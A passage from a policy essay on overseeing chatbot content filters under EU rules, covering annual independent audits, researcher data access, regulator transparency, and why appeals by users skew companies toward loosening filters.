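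Outside scrutiny is the best protection against a company that judges itself too leniently. From January 2027, OpenAI will need an independent audit of its designated service at least once a year, according to Search Engine Journal. Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data for work on systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on the interface. Researchers will learn little about blocked replies through either right unless regulators treat ordinary chat as part of the service.

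Regulators also need scrutiny. The Commission didn't publish its decision to fine X, and the public could read it only after a committee of the US House of Representatives released it (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). If a regulator privately persuades a company to tighten a filter, users can't tell whether the law required the change.

Another gap in notice and appeal is that they serve only the person in the conversation. The people an inciting reply targets usually never learn that a chatbot wrote it, so they can't complain. A company that listened only to appeals would therefore hear many reasons to loosen its filter and few to tighten it. Auditors could correct for this by having members of frequently targeted groups help choose the test requests and label the replies. These members could also identify harmless messages about their own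 lives that a filter wrongly blocks.
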